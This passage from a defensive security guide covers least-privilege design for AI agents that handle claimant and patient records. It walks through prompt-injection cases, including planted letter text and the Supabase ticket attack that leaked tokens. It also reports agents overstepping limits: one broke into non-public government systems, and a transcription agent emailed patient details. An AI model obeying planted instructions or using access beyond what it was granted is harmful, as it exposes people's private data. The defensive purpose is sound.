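With both limits in place, the agent still reads outsiders' text, opens private data and sends email. On a literal reading, it fails Willison's test, and it also fails Meta's rule unless the fixed address counts as a trusted recipient. But an attacker who took over the agent could do little more than make it email a claimant about her own case. The tests are useful for spotting a dangerous design, but they are based on the kinds of access an agent has, not the amount, so an agent that can read one record gets the same result as one that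 can read 2,000,000.

Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session, if the change can't be reversed. The benefits agent might check an employer's website, lose its ability to communicate for the rest of the session, and only then open a record. Any instruction planted on the website would still be in the model's context, but the agent couldn't send the record out. A clerk or a separate program would have to send the reply.

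### What the tests miss

Willison's original test covers only the theft of data. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers the harm an agent can do by changing things, and recommended it as the best practical advice then available. Willison soon had doubts about one part of it, pointing out on Hacker News (as simonw) that Meta's diagram labels the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state as safe, even though it can do harm without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads letters and books appointments could fill the office's calendar with false bookings without opening a claimant's record.

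Altering records can also lead to theft later. Suppose the benefits agent may update a claimant's address, as many people writing to the office would want. A paragraph planted in a letter makes it change someone else's address to one the attacker uses. Nothing leaves the office that day, but the following week its ordinary mailing system posts a payment statement to the new address. The safeguard of writing only to the address on file therefore fails if the agent can change that address because a letter tells it to.

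DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing*, an official record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a computer vision tool that extracts addresses and reference numbers from child maintenance letters returned as undeliverable. This is part of a process that ends with updated citizen details in the department's systems. The tool cannot freely choose its actions, but an office that replaced it with an agent that can would need to treat each address change as a sensitive action in its own right.

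Dividing work into sessions can also leave a gap. For example, one session reads a letter and saves a summary in the claimant's notes. A later session, which handles no letters, opens the record and can send email. It seems to have only two of Meta's properties, but the summary may contain a sentence that an attacker wrote. The inventory will show this risk only if whoever compiles it has asked who could have written each field.

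Some leaks involve no attacker. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one at an Ontario hospital in 2024. A meeting agent joined a doctors' call through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. Meta explicitly says that its Rule of Two does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. Anyone who uses only the Rule of Two could approve an agent that never processes outsiders' text but has far more access than it needs.

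### How many records could be lost

Reach is the most that an attacker could ever take. Exposure, the number of records actually lost, also depends on how quickly the agent can look them up and how long the theft goes on:

exposure = min(reach, lookup rate × time to detection)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. Suppose the database answers up to five lookups a second from the agent's account, nothing caps the number of lookups per letter, and the office takes 24 hours to notice and stop the theft. In those 86,400 seconds, the attacker gets 432,000 records, or about a fifth of the 2,000,000 in the database. Taking the rest would take about three and a half more days. A clerk opening one record a minute around the clock would need 300 days to open 432,000.

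Five lookups a second is 60 times the agent's normal rate. It is the right figure for the calculation because an attacker can use any speed the database allows. An attacker who took one record every twelve seconds, around the clock, would get only 7,200 a day, but the traffic would look much less strange. Over seven weeks, roughly as long as the HSE intruder stayed hidden, that would add up to 352,800 records, not far below the total at the faster rate.

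The table shows how much could be lost at five lookups a second, depending on the agent's reach and the office's reaction time. The 62 hours run from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday.

| Records the account can read | Stopped after 10 minutes | After 24 hours | After 62 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 (every claimant) | 3,000 | 432,000 | 1,116,000 |
| 50,000 (one district) | 3,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
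| 3,000 (one day's letter writers) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 (the claimant whose letter it is handling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Narrow permissions keep the loss small even if the response is slow, whereas with the widest permissions the loss depends almost entirely on how fast somebody reacts. It's safer to rely on narrow permissions than on a quick response, because the office can set the permissions itself and check them in an afternoon, but it can only guess its detection time until something goes wrong. The bottom row applies to each letter, so an attacker who could pose as many different claimants could still collect records one at a time, if the replies went somewhere the attacker could read them.

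The estimate can be badly wrong if its rate counts tool calls instead of records. If the office's search function returns 100 records per call, five calls a second would empty the database in 67 minutes, so detection after 24 hours would come far too late. The time must also include the wait until someone stops the agent, because the agent keeps running while a midnight alert waits for the morning shift. Switching off the account outside the agent's ten-hour working day would cut the 24-hour figure from 432,000 records to 180,000 with almost no drawback. A slow route for sending data out, such as a mail system that accepts only short messages, could lower it further.

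The formula also assumes that the agent cannot exceed its permissions. Bettelheim, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia in 2026 broke into non-public parts of a government network. An agent that finds a flaw in the systems around it can reach more than its documented permissions allow.

The number of records exposed doesn't measure how sensitive they are. The address of one person hiding from a violent partner may matter more than 10,000 payment dates. The office can run the same calculation for altered records, using how many the agent could change and how fast. It should then check whether it could find and restore the old values. Backups help with altered records, but they don't undo the disclosure of stolen ones.

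### What the law counts as necessary

Public bodies have a legal duty to limit access to personal data, however much risk they are willing to accept. Article 5(1)(c) of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The EU's GDPR has the same requirement, known as data minimisation.

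The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considered agents in a January 2026 report. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* tells organisations not to give an agent information just because it might be useful later. They need a justifiable reason for the agent both to have the information and to use it. The ICO compares the tools that manage this access to least privilege. An organisation must also carry out a data protection impact assessment if it finds that an agent is likely to put people's information at high risk, as an agent with access to 2,000,000 benefit records surely would.

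Whether an agent's access to a record is necessary depends on how the organisation states its purpose. If the purpose is to answer claimants' letters, the office might argue that the agent needs every record, since anyone could write in, but answering the letter it has just received takes only one. The ICO warns against purposes broad enough to cover anything an agent might do, which favours the narrower version. Among the organisations it consulted, one group wanted people to widen access gradually as an agent proved reliable, while another preferred to provide more context from the start because agents then perform better. The second group may be right about performance, but better performance alone does not make access necessary.

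The ICO does not intend the report as formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The ICO planned to begin consulting in 2026 on updated guidance about automated decisions. Article 5 is binding in the meantime.

HIPAA, the US federal law on health information, has its own version of least privilege, the "minimum necessary" standard in its Privacy Rule. According to the US health department's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, hospitals, insurers and their contractors must take reasonable steps to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to what the purpose requires. Each organisation must identify which people or groups need access, to which types of information and under what conditions. If a job requires the entire medical record, the organisation must state this in its policies and justify it.

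The minimum necessary standard does not apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives information for treatment, and hospitals may also let doctors and nurses see a patient's entire record as needed. A hospital could therefore have a lawful basis for giving a clinical agent very wide access, but this would not reduce the damage a hijacked agent could do. In treatment, security is a stronger reason than the standard to narrow the agent's permissions.

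HHS last revised that explanation in 2003, long before anyone had to decide whether a language model belonged to a class of persons with job duties. Its recent statements on AI are brief. Paula Stannard, who directs the office that enforces HIPAA, said in April 2026 that the law's Security Rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). Her office was also considering changes to the minimum necessary standard.

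A revised Privacy Rule followed on 19 November and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to a GAO notice, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hellman (2026), in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, reports that the rule adopts many proposals from 2021 with modifications and makes it easier to share information for care coordination. One of those proposals would have exempted some disclosures for coordinating an individual's care from the minimum necessary test, according to Crowell's *HHS Proposes to Modernize HIPAA to Facilitate Care Coordination and Case Management*. A hospital that wants an agent to coordinate care should check the final rule's wording on this point before deciding how much the agent may see.

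### Official advice and actual deployments

The strictest official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published in May 2026. The agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The guidance also says that before choosing an agent for a repetitive job, an organisation should consider other solutions, including dropping the process if it has little value.

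One of their hypothetical cases resembles the benefits office. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and checks the permissions only on the day it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action came from the agent's trusted account.

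Taken literally, this advice rules out the benefits agent, since a claimant's earnings and housing payments are sensitive. But the rest of the document is less absolute. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, extend an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and require human approval before actions such as deleting critical records. They seem to expect agents to do consequential work eventually, since some of these measures would otherwise make little sense. But they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

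DWP's official records show that it uses language models on sensitive mail but gives them very little power. Its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, describes two tools that read about 25,000 scanned documents a day, more than eight times the hypothetical office's mail. One looks for signs that a person may need urgent help, such as mentions of suicide or domestic violence. The other sorts the remaining letters into nine themes, such as a change of address.

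The system redacts personal data before either tool analyses a letter. The tools run without an internet connection. They use BART, a small model by current standards, only to choose among set labels. Staff receive the labels and a daily list of document references, then look up the original letters themselves and decide what to do. The tools play no part in decisions about benefits.

These tools are classifiers, not agents, and they easily pass both Willison's test and the Rule of Two. They read outsiders' text, but they have no records to search and no way to send anything, so no letter could make the system email out another person's file. Planted text might still get a letter the wrong label, and someone who posted hundreds of fake emergencies could delay help for people in real ones.

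The pressure to go further is strongest in health care. Bettelheim reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials in which 28% said their organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Seventy-two percent said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Imprivata, a digital security company, commissioned the survey and benefits from alarming results. The 72% figure covers AI tools of any kind, so it does not show that 72% of organisations have unapproved agents. Even a much lower share would be a problem, because an organisation can't list the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about.

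Slow services also harm people, which is a serious reason to use AI on this work. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that flags benefit claimants' online messages when they may indicate a risk of harm. The manual flagging it replaced took over 24 hours. Staff take about 20 minutes to trace the right address for each returned child maintenance letter, which adds up to nearly 1,700 hours a month for 5,000 letters. Human clerks also have wide access to records, make mistakes and fall for tricks, so refusing to use an agent doesn't eliminate the risk.

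But most of the benefits in DWP's records come from reading and sorting, which require neither a search of every claimant's record nor an open email account. The hypothetical office can get those benefits first. It could then let the agent draft replies with access to one claimant's record at a time, while clerks send the replies and make any changes to records. This still goes further than the six agencies' literal advice, and the office would have to justify it. Letting the agent send replies unattended would save up to another 50 staff hours a day, which the office should weigh against the added risk. With the agent's current permissions, the office could lose 432,000 records to one successful attack letter.

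## Giving the agent its own identity and narrow permissions

The office can cut that loss sharply by lending the agent the permissions of the caseworker it is helping, or by issuing it a short-lived token for each case. At present the agent uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

| How the agent gets access | Records it can read while handling one letter | Records one successful attack letter could expose in 24 hours |
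|---|---|---|
| Broad service account | 2,000,000 | 432,000 |
| The caseworker's permissions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| A token for one case | 1 | 1 |

Broad service accounts are popular because nobody has to work out in advance what the agent will need. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes how organisations usually give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might require. The agent then holds all of them during every task.

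### An identity for each agent

The agent should have its own identity under any of these arrangements. If it shares a login with other programs, the office can't tell from the logs which of them opened a record, and it can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking theirs.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys, keep a registry of approved agents, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed there. Organisations should also regularly compare the registry with the agents running. Attackers can steal keys that an organisation never changes, shares among several agents or protects badly.

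Giving an agent its own identity limits its access only if the roles assigned to that identity are narrow. Microsoft (2026) pairs the two, and points out that a misconfigured permission may do more damage with an agent than with a traditional service account, because an agent can work across several systems in one task. The software around the model should also hold the keys and attach them to each tool call. If the keys are never in the model's input, instructions planted in a document can't get the model to reveal them.

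### Borrowing a caseworker's permissions

Suppose each caseworker covers a district of 50,000 claimants. An agent that works with a caseworker's permissions can expose at most those 50,000 records, a fortieth of the database. This is an improvement, but at five lookups a second an attacker would have all of them in under three hours.

The caseworker's limits apply to the agent only if every tool call includes the caseworker's identity. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists leaving it out as a common mistake, because the systems that receive the calls then can't apply those limits and every call runs with the agent's own permissions.

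A person's permissions also tend to include some that everyone has forgotten. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), the 2024 Ontario leak, in which a meeting agent emailed patients' details to a list of 65 people, began with one of these. A doctor who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address for a regular meeting about liver patients, against hospital policy. The organiser never took him off the invitation, so the meeting stayed in his personal calendar.

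In September 2024 a doctor installed Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, on his own device. On 23 September the tool found the link to a meeting in his calendar and joined it. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the doctor had stopped attending, but his AI agent went in his place.

Of the 65 people on the list, 53 told the hospital they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't reply.

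The leftover invitation had done no harm for fifteen months because the doctor didn't use it, but the tool used it within the month. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital audit how it removes departing staff's access, including calendar invitations, and that hosts manually admit each participant to such meetings. The benefits office should likewise clean up its caseworkers' permissions before it lets an agent use them.

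Even a tidy set of permissions covers a caseworker's whole job, though, and the agent needs only enough for one letter.

### A token for one case

An access token is a digital credential stating what its holder may do, on which data and until when. Most large web services issue tokens through a standard called OAuth, which lets someone connect an app to an account without giving the app a password. The benefits office could use it like this:

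1. Ordinary software matches the incoming letter to a claimant, using the reference number, before the model reads any of it.
2. The agent's software contacts an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. It proves its own identity, presents the responsible caseworker's token, and asks for access to this claimant's record.
3. The server checks that the agent is in the registry and that the caseworker may see the record. It then issues a token that allows reading this one record, works only with the benefits database, and expires in ten minutes.
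4. The agent's software attaches the token to each lookup the model requests.
5. Software in front of the database checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended service and claimant number at every lookup.

The model doesn't do the matching because, if it chose the claimant, a paragraph planted in its input could make it request a token for someone else's record.

OAuth's standard permissions, called scopes, are too coarse to limit an agent to one task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope normally covers a type of action, such as reading email, rather than the particular action a task needs. *OAuthHub* (2026) gives the example of Slack's add-on for Google Drive, which creates files and changes who can see them but gets permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files. At the benefits office, a scope for "read claimant records" would leave the agent's reach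 at 2,000,000 records.

Two extensions to OAuth fill the gap. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field that can specify much finer limits. In an example from Protocol Explorer's *OAuth 2.0 — Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)*, a banking app requests permission for one payment of €250 to a named recipient, and the payments service enforces exactly those limits. For the office, the field would contain the claimant number and the word "read".

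Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the other extension, token exchange, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. It lets the agent's software trade the caseworker's token for the narrower one in step 3. The new token can represent either delegation or impersonation. A delegation token identifies both the caseworker and the agent acting for them. Protocol Explorer explains that an impersonation token has no field for the agent and looks just like one the caseworker obtained personally. The office should use delegation, because otherwise its logs will show caseworkers opening records that the agent opened.

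Systems from different suppliers may record delegation differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing specifications don't define one across token types. Until suppliers agree on a format, the office should test whether the agent's name is still in the token after each exchange.

The check in step 5 has to happen every time. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer-support tickets and look up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps using stored permission decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. Poor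 separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

This is a failure of Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation. A milder version can occur with tokens. If a caseworker loses access to a record at noon, a token issued a minute earlier may work until it expires. A ten-minute lifetime keeps that gap short and limits how long someone could use a stolen token. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically.

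### Row-level limits in the database

The database can apply the same limit itself. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can turn on row-level security for a table and write a rule such as "show a row only if its claimant number matches the current case". PostgreSQL then adds that condition to every query from an account subject to the rule, so an agent that asks for all 2,000,000 claimants gets only the one row for the current case.

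The current case number must come from the token, and the model must have no way to change it. If the agent writes its own SQL and the database keeps the case number in an ordinary session setting, a planted paragraph might make the model change that setting before it runs its query. Giving the agent a few fixed lookup functions instead avoids this.

Some accounts are exempt from row-level rules. In PostgreSQL these include administrators with full rights, any account with a bypass attribute and, by default, the table's owner. If somebody turns on row-level security without writing any rules, the database denies access to every row as a fail-safe default. According to a community post on Supabase's website, developers see the app break and conclude that row-level security is the problem. They are understandably tempted to connect through an exempt account, which makes the app work again but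 removes the protection.

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an agent using an exempt account can leak private data from a database on Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting service. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's connector, using a service account that bypasses all row-level rules. One ticket contains planted instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor follows the instructions, and the attacker reads the tokens in the ticket.

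Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the connector doesn't bypass row-level security, which "remain[s] fully enforced", but conceded that the connector had been running with higher privileges. The dispute is mostly about wording, since the rules still applied to every account they covered, but the connector's account wasn't one of them. Supabase said no customer had reported a leak through the connector.

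Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings to the model, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It now recommends read-only access to a single project by default. As Willison points out, read-only access would have blocked this attack, because the attacker got the stolen data out by having it written to the database. Read-only access wouldn't be enough at the benefits office, where the agent can also send email.

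Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning live records. An office whose agent answers real claimants can't follow that advice, so it needs to be certain that the row-level rules apply to the agent's account. A simple test is to log in with the agent's credentials for one case and request another claimant's record.

### Scopes for health records

Hospitals have a ready-made way to write narrow permissions. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health records, and SMART on FHIR is a set of rules for using OAuth with it. A typical scope looks like this:

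`patient/Observation.rs`

"Observation" is FHIR's name for measurements and test results, and "rs" means that the app may read and search them. Other letters allow it to create, update or delete them. The word before the slash determines whose records the scope covers, and its three possible values closely match the benefits office's choices:

- `system/` is for a program working without a user, like a service account.
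- `user/` covers the records that the signed-in member of staff may see.
- `patient/` covers one patient. When a doctor opens an app from a patient's record, the hospital's system can send the patient's identifier along with the token.

The current version of SMART also lets a hospital narrow a scope by category, for instance to laboratory results only. An agent that explains blood tests would then have no access to referral letters or scanned documents. This protects the patient's privacy and keeps the agent from reading a lot of text in which an outsider could have planted instructions.

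These scopes work only if the hospital's server enforces them, and a hospital can still request broader access than the agent needs. For example, `patient/*.rs` lets an agent read everything the server offers about one patient. A one-patient scope doesn't cover a search such as "find the diabetic patients who are overdue for a check-up", but ordinary software can run that search and give the agent one patient at a time.

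### Two hundred hostile letters

Case-bound tokens change what an attacker can gain by persistence. Suppose someone sends the benefits office 200 hostile letters, each naming a different claimant and each with an independent 5% chance of taking over the agent. At least one will almost certainly succeed. With the broad service account, one success is enough to expose 432,000 records in a day. With case-bound tokens, the expected loss is

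200 letters × 5% × 1 record = 10 records

If all 200 letters were about the same claimant, they would expose only her record. The calculation also applies only if the office hasn't yet limited the agent to the addresses on file.

Impersonating claimants then becomes the main weakness, because it doesn't require taking over the agent. An attacker can write a letter in a claimant's name asking for a summary of her recent payments. The software matches the letter to her record, the server issues a correct token, and the model answers as it should. If the office sends replies to whatever address a letter gives, 200 such letters could expose 200 records, 20 times as many as with the planted instructions. A more resistant model wouldn't help, since none of the letters contains an attack on the model.

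A claimant number does not prove who wrote a letter, because it appears on every letter the office sends. For online messages, the office can require claimants to sign in, then issue the agent's token based on that login. For paper letters, it still has to rely on the address on file, so it should check any change of address separately, for example by writing to the old address first.

Clerks have always dealt with forged letters, and a clerk might notice that several claimants seem to have the same handwriting or turn of phrase. An agent that starts afresh with each letter can't compare them, so the office needs other software to look for such patterns across the mail.

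### Computing the smallest set of permissions

A case-bound token determines which record the agent can open, but the office must also decide which functions the agent can call. Services often bundle their functions into overlapping scopes.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat this as an optimisation problem. MiniScope begins with a service's published list of scopes and the functions that each one allows. For each request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope chooses the scopes that cover the plan at the lowest total cost. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it allows. In symbols, MiniScope minimises

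Σ cost(*s*) · *x*(*s*)

where *x*(*s*) is 1 if it selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't. For every call in the plan, it must select at least one scope that allows the call.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can give an agent more access overall than choosing one broader scope that covers every call. Suppose an agent needs a claimant's payment history and contact details for a letter. A "payments" scope allows four functions, a "contacts" scope allows three others, and an "enquiries" scope allows six, including both of the functions needed. The two narrower scopes together give the agent seven functions, while "enquiries" alone gives it six. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

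If the agent lacks a permission, MiniScope prompts the user to refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or permanently. The agent gets a session token and never receives the user's real credentials. MiniScope adds those to a call only after checking that the user has permitted it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also gave language models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked them to choose the scopes. Leading commercial models of late 2025 found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, and open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly chose permissions that were too broad. MiniScope's calculation added only 1% to 6% to the running time, so there is little reason to leave the choice to a model.

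They also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six set-ups that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete emails, although it was advertised as read-only.

Counting functions is a crude measure of danger, because a scope with two functions that delete records counts as narrower than one with five that read them. The scope that scores lowest in a cost model may also not be the only reasonable choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope settles such choices with its cost model without discussing whether the best answer is unique. An office can set its own values in the model, and should give deletion and payment functions very high ones.

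MiniScope has two bigger drawbacks for the benefits office. It can't subdivide a scope, so it doesn't stop an attacker who misuses a function the agent already has. It also relies on a user to approve new permissions, and no user is present when an agent works through the mail unattended. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the user's habits.

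### Rules for individual tool calls

Sending an email can be safe or disastrous depending on the recipient, so it helps to check the details of each call as well as the function. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do this with a policy gate, which is ordinary software outside the model that checks every tool call against fixed rules before it takes effect. For a letter from claimant 4471, the rules might be:

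- allow a record lookup if the claimant number is 4471;
- allow an email if the recipient is the address on file for claimant 4471;
- forbid any change of address.

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule covers. These rules would stop both the four lookups in the planted paragraph and the email to the attacker. When Progent blocks a call, it sends the model an error message with the reason, so the agent can continue the legitimate part of the task.

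Writing rules by hand for every task would take far too long, so Progent uses a language model to write them. The model drafts the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. For instance, if the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, nobody can know which tools it needs until it opens the email.

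The danger is obvious, because the email might contain planted instructions that persuade the model to loosen the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent. The current version of Progent addresses it by comparing the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that rules *P* allow, Progent automatically accepts new rules *P′* only when

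*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the solver finds even one such call, the change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Adaptive attacks that the team designed raised the success rate against Progent only slightly.

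In the main test, every proposed expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% figure therefore measures how well a language model writes rules, not how well the solver's check protects them. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes required approval, so human review might be practical. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

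Progent relies on the user's request being trustworthy, which is a problem for the benefits office, where the request is a letter from a stranger. If a model drafted the first rules from that letter, a planted paragraph could influence them, and the solver would have no earlier rules to compare them with.

The office should therefore write the rules itself for each common kind of enquiry, and let ordinary software fill in the claimant number and address. Progent supports fixed rules like these, and rules written by a model can't override what they forbid. A model could still suggest tighter limits for a particular letter. None of these rules can prevent a misleading reply to the right person, because they check where an email is going, not whether its contents are true.

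### When nobody can predict what a task needs

The strict rules above work for a letter about one claimant's payments, but some tasks are much harder to anticipate. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task may not be known until the user types it, and it may change a minute later. An agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project needs permission to write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may contain untrusted text. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose track of its work.

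The benefits office would have the same problem if a landlord wrote about forty tenants, or a couple wrote about two linked claims. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a related gap in which a permitted call returns something new, such as a link to a partner's record, that nobody has decided the agent may use.

But much of a public service's work is repetitive. DWP's letter-sorting tool, for example, sorts letters into only nine themes. The benefits office can define permissions for the most common types of letter and send the rest to clerks. If one letter in twenty didn't fit those types, clerks would handle 150 a day and the agent would handle the other 2,850.

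Software can also work out narrow permissions after a task arrives. *Beyond OAuth* proposes a system that authorises the specific operations a task implies, instead of whole types of action. In tests that included AgentDojo, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. As with Progent, someone trustworthy has to state the task.

An agent can also start with very little access and request more when necessary. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system that pauses when an agent is about to send a piece of private data to a new recipient. It asks the user and saves the answer for that data and recipient. It blocked every disclosure attack they tried and lowered the agent's task success rate by up to 10%. They designed it for personal assistants, whose users decide about their own data. At the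 benefits office, the question would have to go to a caseworker, never to the person who wrote the letter.

Hospitals have the strongest case for flexible access, because a delay can kill a patient. If an unconscious patient arrives in the emergency department, the doctor may need records they can't normally open. Many hospital systems therefore have a "break-glass" override. The doctor states a reason and gets access immediately, and the system logs the event for later review. In the US, HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information in an emergency.

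An agent can work with an emergency override, but a member of staff should invoke it, because an attacker could easily plant "This is an emergency" in a referral note. When a doctor invokes the override, the hospital can issue the agent a new token that gives it access to that patient's allergies, medicines and history for an hour. The agent gets what it needs at once, and its access to other patients' records doesn't change. If staff have to use the override every day, the ordinary permissions are too narrow and the hospital should widen them, because people stop thinking carefully about an override they use all the time.

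## Isolating where the agent runs and where it can send data

Tokens and policy gates control a model's tool calls, but an attacker may not need the model. Suppose a letter arrives with a payslip attached as a PDF, and the program that converts PDFs to text has a flaw that lets a specially made file run commands. The attacker who made the PDF can then run a program on the agent's machine. That program can read any files and keys stored there, connect to any system the network lets it reach, and send out whatever it finds.

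Isolation limits what such a program can do. It matters even more for agents, such as coding agents, that run commands as part of their work. The benefits agent only looks up records and writes replies, so the office shouldn't give it a command line.

### File restrictions, containers and small virtual machines

Programs open files and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can take control of the whole machine, so the ways of isolating a program differ mainly in how much of the kernel the program can reach.

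Process and file restrictions are the lightest kind of sandbox. The operating system confines a program to certain folders and blocks its network connections, so a hijacked PDF converter can't read keys kept in another folder. A container also hides other programs and their files from the program inside it. Either way, the program still makes system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine.

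gVisor puts a user-space kernel in between. This is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, so an attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor first and can then reach only part of the real kernel. A small virtual machine, such as the ones Firecracker creates, has a whole kernel of its own, which the processor keeps apart from the host machine. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel must still break the software that runs the virtual machine.

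Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the four methods like this:

| Method | Strength | Slowdown | Complexity | What an attacker needs to get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process and file restrictions | Good | Very low | Low | A flaw in the shared kernel |
| Container | Depends on the setup | Low | Medium | A flaw in the shared kernel, or a careless setting |
| gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium | A flaw in gVisor, then usually one in the kernel |
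| Small virtual machine | Excellent if set up correctly | High | Medium to high | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |

*SideKernel* (2026) also ranks containers below small virtual machines and notes that Amazon uses Firecracker to run its cloud customers' code. The choice between gVisor and a virtual machine is less clear. Anthropic warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer, because their security depends on the software that runs them and imitates their hardware.

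gVisor's slowdown depends heavily on the work. It adds almost nothing to pure calculation, roughly doubles the time of a simple system call, and can make a program that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower. But an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a health technology company, where gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20% to 40% to the time needed to read files in sequence, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer.

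Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. If the benefits office started a new one for each of its 3,000 letters, startup would add up to about six minutes over a ten-hour day. Loading the agent's software would take longer, but the office could do that in advance for the next letter. *Sandlock* (2026) objects that containers and small virtual machines are out of proportion for a command that runs for 50 milliseconds, and proposes file and process restrictions that start in under 10 milliseconds. The objection is fair for agents that run thousands of tiny commands, but the benefits office would need only one new virtual machine every twelve seconds.

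Using a fresh virtual machine for each letter seems worthwhile here, because when the office deletes the machine after the reply, it also deletes any program that came in with the letter.

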